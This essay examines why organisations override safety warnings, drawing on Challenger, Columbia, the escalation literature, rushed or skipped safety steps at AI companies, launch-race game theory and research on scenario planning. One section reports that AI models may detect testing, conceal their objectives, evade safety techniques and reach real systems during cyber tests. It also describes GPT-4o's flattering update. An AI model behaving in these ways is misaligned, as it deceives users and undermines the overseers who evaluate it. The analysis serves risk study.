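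Students responsible for the failing choice picked about as many critical reports as favourable ones, as did everyone else. But their ratings leaned towards continuing by 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, while the ratings of students who had inherited the choice matched the baseline. The responsible students then gave the failing division €11 million to €12 million of an available €20 million, while the others gave it roughly €8.5 million to €9 million. The slant in the responsible students' ratings explained part of that gap.

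The slant is small, and the participants were students with nothing at stake. Still, it suggests that a chief executive may ask for the critical report, read all of it, and discount it anyway. A better check is to have someone with no part in the plan rate the same report.

Rules that punish bad news can lead people to resist acknowledging it and commit further. In *Banking on Commitment*, a study of commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating when the bank was ready to intervene, and then committed more to that borrower. A capability threshold that triggers expensive safeguards could create the same temptation, since a team can avoid the safeguards by judging that its model falls just below the threshold.

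### Why staff keep quiet

Some warnings never reach leaders. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argue that staff often withhold bad news because of what managers believe. Many managers fear negative feedback. They may also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions, set up few channels for criticism and react badly to it. Employees discuss their experiences with each other and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They then stay silent without being told to, and managers may sincerely believe that they agree.

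That paper proposes a theory but presents no data of its own. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries. Of these, 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

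Interviews with forty people can't establish how common silence is or whether the concerns were justified. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the percentages. A promise not to punish anyone addresses only the fear of punishment, and doesn't help an engineer who expects colleagues to see her as difficult or who saw the last three warnings change nothing.

### The night before the Challenger launch

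The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented case of staff speaking up and failing to stop a launch. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was made of segments joined end to end, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

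For the morning of 28 January 1986 forecasters expected temperatures far below those of any previous launch. On the coldest launch so far, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C). The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the discussion on the evening of the 27th:

1. Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers early in the evening that they were worried about the cold. At 8:45 p.m. Florida time a larger teleconference began between Utah, Marshall and the launch site, with 34 participants.
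2. The engineers presented charts that they had put together that afternoon. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the seals, argued that cold rubber would be slower to close the gap in the joint. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.
3. NASA's managers attacked the evidence. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.
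4. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their case. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said that this had to be a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, Lund among them, then agreed to launch. They did not poll the engineers.
5. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Its new statement called the temperature data inconclusive and relied on the second seal to hold if the first one failed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice-president signed it.
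6. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven astronauts died.

Before a shuttle flight, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly told the commission that on this night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. No one had announced a new rule, but the burden of proof shifted when NASA's managers asked whether the data proved that cold caused the damage. Thiokol's data could not prove that, but they could not prove that the seals would work either, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. Inconclusive data would normally have kept the shuttle on the ground, but with the burden reversed, they allowed the launch.

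Leaders who are committed to a plan can reverse the burden of proof, so that the plan goes ahead unless someone can show that it is unsafe. This matters most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new hazard, because whoever has to prove their case will then fail. Anthropic rightly put the burden on showing safety when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Reversing the burden of proof also affected which flights people examined. The group discussed temperature mainly by comparing flights with seal damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission later included flights without seal damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody charted them that evening. A group that had to prove the launch safe would have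 had more reason to examine the flights without seal damage.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Over several years, they and their engineers had come to believe that the damage to the shuttle's seals was an acceptable risk. Vaughan had set out to study the misconduct described in the familiar account, in which managers under schedule pressure knew the seals were dangerous and risked seven lives anyway.

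Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, concluded that a seal could lose more material than this and still work, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight succeeded. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the team repeated these steps and accepted a little more. Damage that had violated the design became the standard for judging the next flight. In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals, and Mulloy waived it before each later flight. In her account, these waivers followed NASA's procedure.

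Her account also explains why the engineers did so badly on the teleconference. For years they had helped certify the seals as acceptable. Then they proposed a temperature limit that appeared in no earlier document, and although their organisation expected numbers, they backed it largely with observation and judgement.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Managers who knowingly gamble can be punished or replaced, but if a whole team has redefined the danger, honest replacements who inherit the same files will probably reach the same decision. Vaughan's explanation doesn't fully account for the "management hat" remark, which suggests that the speaker knew what the engineering answer was. There was probably both a slow redefinition over several years and pressure in the last half-hour.

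### Columbia and the space-station date

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The design rules required that nothing strike the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) saw the same normalisation as with the seals.

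The board also found that a fixed launch date led managers to lose sight of the total risk they had accepted. After large cost overruns on the International Space Station, NASA had promised to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. This required ten shuttle flights in less than sixteen months, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. As delays used up the spare time in the schedule, the programme accepted small risks to save days.

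Foam was one of these risks. In October 2002 a piece of it hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers ordered an analysis but let the next flights, including Columbia's, go ahead before it was due. Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The chair of the mission's management team did look into NASA's earlier reasons for accepting foam strikes, partly because a weak justification could delay the next flight. The board wrote that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had.

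Pressure to meet the deadline led NASA staff to ignore foam without being ordered to. They did so through many small decisions, each of which looked reasonable and saved a few days.

### The case for staying committed

Committing to a launch date is useful because hundreds of people plan their work around it. If the leader reconsiders the date whenever someone is worried, nobody can plan, and staff may learn to raise safety concerns to win unrelated arguments.

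Most warnings also turn out to be wrong, or to concern problems that do no harm. Suppose staff raise twenty serious concerns before each launch, and one launch in fifty ends in disaster because of one of them. A leader who dismissed every concern would be right 999 times out of 1,000. Shuttle managers had seen 24 successful flights when Thiokol's engineers objected.

Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable the ending was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. Accident inquiries also leave out the launches that went well after a manager overruled the engineers, and the delays that turned out to be unnecessary. The experiments have a related weakness. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students lacked the information to work out which division deserved the money, so nobody can call their choices mistakes.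 Many of the students in the 1993 study sensibly wanted to spread their risk and avoid abrupt changes.

Given these objections, Challenger and Columbia can't show that leaders should usually heed warnings, and Staw's experiment can't show that persistence is usually wrong. But the example of the thousand warnings is weaker than it seems, because being right 999 times is a poor record if the one mistake kills people and checking each warning would have taken a day.

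Other findings don't depend on how things turned out. Schultze and colleagues compared the ratings of responsible students with a neutral baseline, so the slant they found doesn't depend on whether the division deserved the money. Vaughan relied heavily on documents that NASA wrote before the accident. The reversed burden of proof would have been a procedural flaw even if Challenger had landed safely, because treating missing evidence as permission to launch doesn't separate safe launches from unsafe ones. The evidence on silence is weaker, but it affects the objection itself, because a leader who hears only some of the warnings can't know how many of them were false.

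### Signs to look for before an exercise

Someone preparing an exercise can look for these mechanisms in meeting notes, test reports and a few private conversations.

- Escalation of commitment: the person who will judge the warning also chose the plan. Critical reports get detailed questions about method, while favourable ones of the same quality get none. People defend the plan by citing what it has already cost or how nearly finished it is.
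- Ratings bent to avoid a penalty: results cluster just below the level that would trigger safeguards, or staff argue about the rating more than about the hazard.
- Silence: staff name problems in private that appear in no minutes. Nobody can recall a bad result that reached the decision owner in the past few months, or what happened to the last person who brought one.
- Normalisation of deviance: the team has granted the same exception several times. Its main argument for the next exception is that nothing went wrong after the last one, and the current limit is looser than the one in the original document.
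- Reversed burden of proof: people ask "Can you show that it's dangerous?" more often than "Can you show that it's safe?", and "inconclusive" counts as a pass.
- Pressure from a fixed date: staff describe a safety problem by the number of days it would cost. Checks move to after the launch, and nobody keeps a list of the risks accepted to save time.

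## What holds a launch date in place at an AI company

Escalation of commitment, silence and a reversed burden of proof can occur in any organisation. Frontier AI companies face further pressures because their rivals are often only a few months behind, they owe huge sums for computing power, and some of their safety tests can no longer distinguish one strong model from the next. Press reports and the companies' accounts describe four releases between 2022 and 2025 in which a developer cut a safety step short, overrode it, skipped it or left it until after the launch.

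### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source told them. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the schedule had been tight but said the team had done enough to support the launch. The team member also said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

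Both accounts can be true. The team may well have run every test it planned. But a week leaves almost no time to follow up a strange result, which can require writing new tests, retraining the model to bring out a hidden ability, or calling in outside experts. If a test had given an ambiguous result on the fifth day, the team would have had to ask for a delay with very little evidence to support it.

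The launch date fell one day before Google's annual developer conference. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2025 alleges that Sam Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google. If true, this would explain why there was so little time for the tests.

Testing periods apparently stayed short. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its 2023 release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time before the model's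 release that month.

Automation answers part of the criticism, because a fixed set of tasks that once took people weeks can now run overnight. It helps less with finding dangers that nobody has written a task for, which seems to be what took two months with GPT-4. Nobody has shown that the later models had such dangers, but a few days of testing could easily miss them.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

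On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI explained how this had happened. The update had done well on its standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impressions to set against the good test results. OpenAI launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

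The A/B test results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreeable answers. The test then measured something close to the same approval, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please people too well.

OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop one. It also said it would test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, and block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. The last promise is the most important because it lets a tester's unease count against a launch without a metric to support it. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since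 a launch blocked on these grounds might never become public.

Being able to withdraw a model quickly also adds to the pressure to keep a launch date. A company that runs a model on its own servers can undo a mistake in days, so launching first and correcting later often looks sensible, and may be when the mistake is an irritating chatbot. The habit becomes dangerous when the same people decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the model doesn't undo the help it has already given.

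### The trial in India

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint safety board to review releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said approval came later.

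OpenAI's management apparently did not tell the board about this. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

In this case, as far as public accounts show, a product team at a partner company could give users the model without waiting for the board, so nobody had to weigh a safety step against the schedule, as somebody did in the other cases. Calling a deployment a small trial makes this easier, because staff may not think of it as a release.

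The same gap could open today, because developers sell their models through several cloud companies. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that checks on customers' identities vary by access channel, according to NDTV Profit.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Google published no model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and limitations. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish such reports, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit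 in Seoul in May 2024.

A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. A week later, Google had still not published it. Google did not say whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes for testing, although the British institute had examined earlier Gemini models. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a short one in mid-April.

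OpenAI did something similar to Google. Nolan and Kahn note that it published its report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles long answers from the web, weeks after launching the tool.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe or that Google had skipped its tests. The harm lies in the timing, because a report published before launch lets outsiders spot a missing test while the company can still run it. Writing the report also forces staff to put their evidence in order, and a company that hasn't finished writing may not know how thin that evidence is. Companies delay the report before they delay the product because a late report draws some criticism, while a late product loses sales. The word "experimental" works like "small trial" did in India, by letting a company reach the public before a duty attached to release takes effect.

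### Why two companies launch when both would rather wait

Competition can push two companies into launching even if both would prefer to wait. Suppose companies A and B each have a model ready and can either launch now or spend three more months on safety work. The market is worth 10 units of profit. If they launch at the same time, each gets 5. If one launches three months earlier, it gets 8 and the other gets 2.

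Launching now also risks an accident. Its expected cost is 2 units for the company that launched, from lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and 1 unit for the other company, because the public and the government will blame the whole industry. Anthropic warned investors of this kind of spillover in its prospectus, saying that an incident at any developer could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). All the numbers in the example are invented.

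| | B waits | B launches now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A launches now** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by launching and 5 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 2 by launching and 1 by waiting. Launching is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both launch and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by waiting. This can happen even if neither is reckless or greedy. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma.

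Launching is the better choice because a head start adds 3 units and the company's own loss from an accident is only 2. If A's leaders came to believe that A would lose 4 units in an accident, waiting would become the better choice whatever B did. The 1 unit of damage to the other company doesn't affect the choice, and it still wouldn't if A's leaders believed the damage was 4 units. Harm to the public doesn't affect it either, unless the leaders care about that harm for its own sake or expect to pay for it.

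Letting B see that A is waiting does not by itself give B a reason to wait. B still gets 6 by launching and 5 by waiting, and now it knows that it would launch alone.

The result changes with a **matched delay**, in which A waits as long as B does. Suppose A announces this policy, keeps its model ready, and can launch within two weeks of B breaking away. B's head start shrinks from three months to two weeks, which is worth about half a unit. B would get about 2.5 by breaking away (its 5, plus 0.5 for the head start, minus 2 for its own accident risk and 1 for A's), compared with 5 by waiting. Two companies that trust each other to wait now have good reason to do so. But if each expects the other to launch, both will still launch, since a company that holds back for two weeks gets 1.5 instead of 2.

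A mutual delay also requires each company to see what the other is doing, and training runs are harder to see than public launches. The software blog Tech Trenches complains that, with Anthropic's delay, nobody outside the company will see the training begin. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls embedding them the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

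Real competition differs from the game in two ways. Companies launch repeatedly, so one that breaks an understanding this spring can expect retaliation in the autumn, which makes cooperation easier. But more than two companies compete, which makes cooperation harder. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Two leaders that agreed to wait three months would give up most of that lead to companies outside the agreement.

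The value of a head start is also uncertain. According to the same article, none of the three main American sellers has stayed ahead for long, which suggests that a lead soon fades. But a short lead can make a delay more damaging to the seller. If a model will be the best available for six months before a rival overtakes it on a fixed date, a three-month delay halves its time in the lead.

OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 doesn't fit the basic game, because the company publicly delayed some work with no assurance that its closest rival would do the same. It announced the pause days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. One explanation is that the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to expect more damage to itself from another accident. Another, from Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom,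 is that more researchers would have left without a pause. Staff who threaten to leave can give a company a reason to delay a launch even when customers and regulators don't.

### Revenue, fixed bills and the stock market

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public picture of how a delay affects a frontier developer's finances. The company's revenue depends on a steady supply of new models but its costs largely don't, so a delay cuts income at once and leaves most costs unchanged. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, Yeni Şafak reports. Other counts are higher, depending on which contracts they include. Many of the payments are due however little of the capacity Anthropic uses, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Customers mostly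 pay for what they use, and many of the largest have no long contract. Almost a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue came from two customers, Dagens PS reports.

Anthropic told investors in its risk factors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. If so, Anthropic made the decision before it listed its shares. It would then have described the delay first as a business risk and five weeks later as a safety measure, and both descriptions may be accurate.

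Wang and Soni report that the company also called the returns on safety work unclear and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic also warned that its directors' duty to consider the public benefit may conflict with its financial performance.

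Even so, Anthropic's cash position suggests it can afford a delay. Mowshowitz notes that in June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. If a 90-day delay cost it 25% of that revenue, the loss would be $4.2 billion, or about 3% of its June holdings. In November it raised another $81 billion in the largest share listing on record (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

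A single delay threatens Anthropic's growth much more than its survival. Dagens PS reports that before the listing, owners were hoping for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028. That revenue would be nearly three times the third quarter's annualized revenue. Growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Leaders who have sold investors on such a forecast will find it hard to announce a slower quarter, even if the company can easily afford one.

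Outside shareholders can't order a launch because, as Mowshowitz explains, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They have to apply pressure indirectly, through the share price, the value of employees' shares and the terms on which the company can borrow. Investors don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced one, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless.

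OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so it will go through the same period of scrutiny later. In August, Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' safety efforts would depend partly on market pressures and partly on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend.

### When tests stop giving an answer

Time, money and competition matter more because safety tests increasingly fail to give clear warnings about the most capable models. One reason is saturation, which occurs when a model scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Suppose last year's model solved 38 of a test's 40 tasks. A new model that solves 39 could be slightly better or several times as capable.

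Anthropic discussed an internal model it calls Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. The company judged that the risk of the most serious harms was still low, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. The passage appears in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily.

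A finding of "no clear danger" can be weak evidence that a model is safe, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that the test never raises a false alarm.

- A good test would detect the ability nine times out of ten. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2%.
- A weak test would detect it two times out of ten. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 17%.
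- A fully saturated test gives the same score whether or not the new ability is there. The chance stays at 20%.

In a launch meeting, all three results might appear on a slide as "no clear danger found". That description would be true of each result, and the people who want to launch have no reason to ask which kind of test produced it.

Another problem besides saturation is that models may notice when someone is testing them. Anthropic described this to investors as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce the company's ability to measure alignment. Some abilities may be discovered only after release, when Anthropic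 might have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release evaluations after models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, NDTV reports. The suspension was prudent, but it left the company knowing less about its next release unless other tests replaced those evaluations.

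Anthropic's risk report is harder to dismiss than a prospectus, because prospectuses tend to overstate risks and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to say it trusted its own assessment less than before. That lower confidence doesn't mean the assessment was a guess, because Anthropic also had other evidence, such as its staff's daily experience with the model.

Weak evidence can lead a lab to be more cautious, as when OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra and tightened its controls. The same uncertainty leads to inaction when leaders require proof of danger before they act. With a launch six weeks away, nobody can build and check a harder test in time to provide that proof.

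### Which pressures an exercise can affect

A scenario exercise is most likely to help with the kind of failure seen in the four releases, because the fixes would have taken little time. Another two weeks of tests for GPT-4o, a hearing for the uneasy testers or a model card on launch day would have delayed OpenAI or Google by days or weeks, without losing them their place in the market. An exercise can reveal such gaps by making people say who would do what. If someone at OpenAI had asked in 2022 how Microsoft would get approval for a trial abroad, the answer might have exposed the gap in the joint board's control. But closing a gap that involves a partner takes both companies, so Microsoft's staff would have needed to take part in the exercise.

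An exercise can't change what a company owes for computing power, but it can help leaders who may be wrong about how much a delay would cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. The model would cover which computing bills continue, what the company has promised its customers, and what happens to cash, financial forecasts and pay. If the result is close to the rough figure for Anthropic above, "we can't afford to wait" becomes a much weaker argument. The delay could also prove alarmingly expensive, particularly for a smaller company with less cash. Leaders would then have a better reason to keep the date, but they would also learn that they can't afford to use a safeguard they are relying on.

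Competitive pressure is harder to change because the rival doesn't take part in the exercise. Players can check whether they have overestimated the value of a head start and revise their estimate of how much an accident would harm their own company. In the launch game, only those two estimates can make waiting the better choice for a company acting alone. A scenario about damage to society in general may move everyone present without changing the commercial case for launching.

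An exercise also can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. It may even do harm if players start treating a vivid story as evidence that the danger is real. But the people running it can show the decision owner a saturated test result and ask whether it would count as a pass, while there is still time to build a better test.

These limits suggest that an exercise is more likely to lead to a few more weeks of testing or a narrower first release than to a delay of several months. Small changes have little effect on a company's revenue or its position against rivals, so leaders have less reason to resist them. A long delay could hurt both, and leaders will probably also need a test result, an incident or a matching promise from a competitor before accepting one.

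## Which exercises change a decision-maker's judgement

An exercise usually has to change what the decision-maker believes about the plan before it can change a release. Researchers have tested whether scenario planning, pre-mortems and organised dissent do this, mostly on students and never, as far as published work shows, on the leaders of an AI company. The evidence is best for two modest effects. Working through several scenarios makes people somewhat more willing to choose a plan they can adjust later, and a pre-mortem lowers their confidence in the plan they are considering. The evidence on games about advanced AI is weaker, because it comes from facilitators' reflections and players' comments.

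### Shell before the oil shock

People usually argue for scenario planning by citing Royal Dutch/Shell, which foresaw the 1973 oil crisis, though not its exact date. Wack (1985), who ran the company's planning team, describes this in *Scenarios*.

The team's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and oil taxes, into four futures. They failed because Shell's top managers could see nothing to do about any of them. The planners then studied the oil-exporting countries one at a time and found that none had both ample reserves and a good use for all the revenue from pumping them. The countries with the most oil therefore had reason to hold production back, whatever the demand.

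In September 1972 the planners showed top management two groups of scenarios. The first had a disruption in oil supply around 1975. In the second, the planners assumed, as most managers did, that there would be enough oil, and worked out what else would have to be true. In the "three miracles" scenario, exploration had to succeed in every oil region at once, exporters had to sell their reserves as fast as consumers wanted them, and no war or accident could interrupt production, because there would be no spare capacity. Wack says the second group got the executives' attention because it undermined assumptions they had relied on.

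Top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and Shell began warning the governments of oil-importing countries. But over the following months, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. The planners therefore aimed the 1973 scenarios at particular managers. They told exploration staff that Shell was about to lose most of its concessions, and refiners that refining would become a low-growth industry. They also worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the crisis came five or fifteen years late. Shell decentralised further, which Wack believes helped its national companies adjust faster.

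Wack's account is weak evidence because he was judging his own work and compares Shell with no similar company or division that planned without scenarios. He also writes that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced the remaining doubters among the managers, so nobody can tell how many would have acted without the embargo. The story is famous because the crisis happened, but a later account in Harvard Business Review (2013) denies that Shell's scenarios were really about predicting the future. If that is right, a successful prediction is a poor test of them. Wack's figure of one third may be the most credible in his account, because as an advocate of the method he had no reason to understate it.

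According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario about a deregulated global market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The same article describes the empirical evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent".

### Confidence and framing

Experiments can supply the comparison that Shell's story lacks, but the early ones contradict each other. In his 1993 paper *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. For example, they might be almost sure that next year's profit margin will fall between 10% and 12% when it could easily be 6%. Schoemaker's business students chose their own strategic issues, forecast quantities such as profit margin or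 market share, and put a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have done the same after further thought without scenarios.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. In their study, psychology undergraduates forecast social trends fifty years ahead, including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who had read none. The difference in design may explain the conflict, and so may the business students' greater knowledge of their subject.

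If Schoemaker is right about how scenarios work, they could also distort a decision-maker's judgement. People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. For example, they may think "a thief uses the model to attack a hospital" is more likely than "somebody uses the model in an attack", although the first can't happen without the second. Schoemaker argues that scenarios reduce overconfidence through this error. A vivid story makes a neglected future seem more likely, so people become less sure of the future they expected. But the two biases may not cancel out exactly, and a chief executive might leave a session taking hospital attacks too seriously and risks outside the story not seriously enough.

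Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An executive with this bias might approve a filter that "stops 97% of attacks" but hesitate over one that "lets 3% through". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their decisions themselves, so the improvement in quality may show only that they liked the method.

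### Experts judging real investments

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) is the study whose setting most resembles a boardroom decision. The researchers worked with American transport agencies that wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to build over the next 30 years. The participants were working experts, including owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, who knew that the agencies would consider their answers.

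1. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure he or she was.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of organisation, and sent out a description to read.
3. At the workshop, the experts on each scenario discussed what it would mean for the region. Each then divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
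4. The experts answered the original questions again.
5. After lunch everyone saw all the scenarios and how each group had scored the investments. The experts then answered the questions a third time.

By the end of the day, 55% of individual judgements had changed at a state transport department and 70% at an ocean port. A change could be as small as one step on the confidence scale. Average confidence at the port hardly changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, which matches the results of neither earlier experiment.

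Experts mostly changed their judgements in the direction their scenario suggested. At the port, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that looked useful in the expert's own scenario became more favourable, and 69% of those about wasteful investments became less favourable. This pattern is better evidence of the scenarios' influence than the number of changes, because random changes would not follow the scenario. But the same experts' votes had decided which investments counted as useful. If an expert changed her mind about a railway for an unrelated reason, that could have affected both her judgement of it and whether it was classed as useful.

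Experts who began fully certain changed about 36% of their judgements after a single scenario in both workshops, while everyone else changed over 70% of theirs. Part of this gap is an artefact of the confidence scale, because someone who starts at the top cannot become more certain. The rest may come from experts dismissing a scenario that did not fit their expectations. A chief executive who has announced a launch date is probably fully certain too, so an exercise is likely to have less effect after the announcement.

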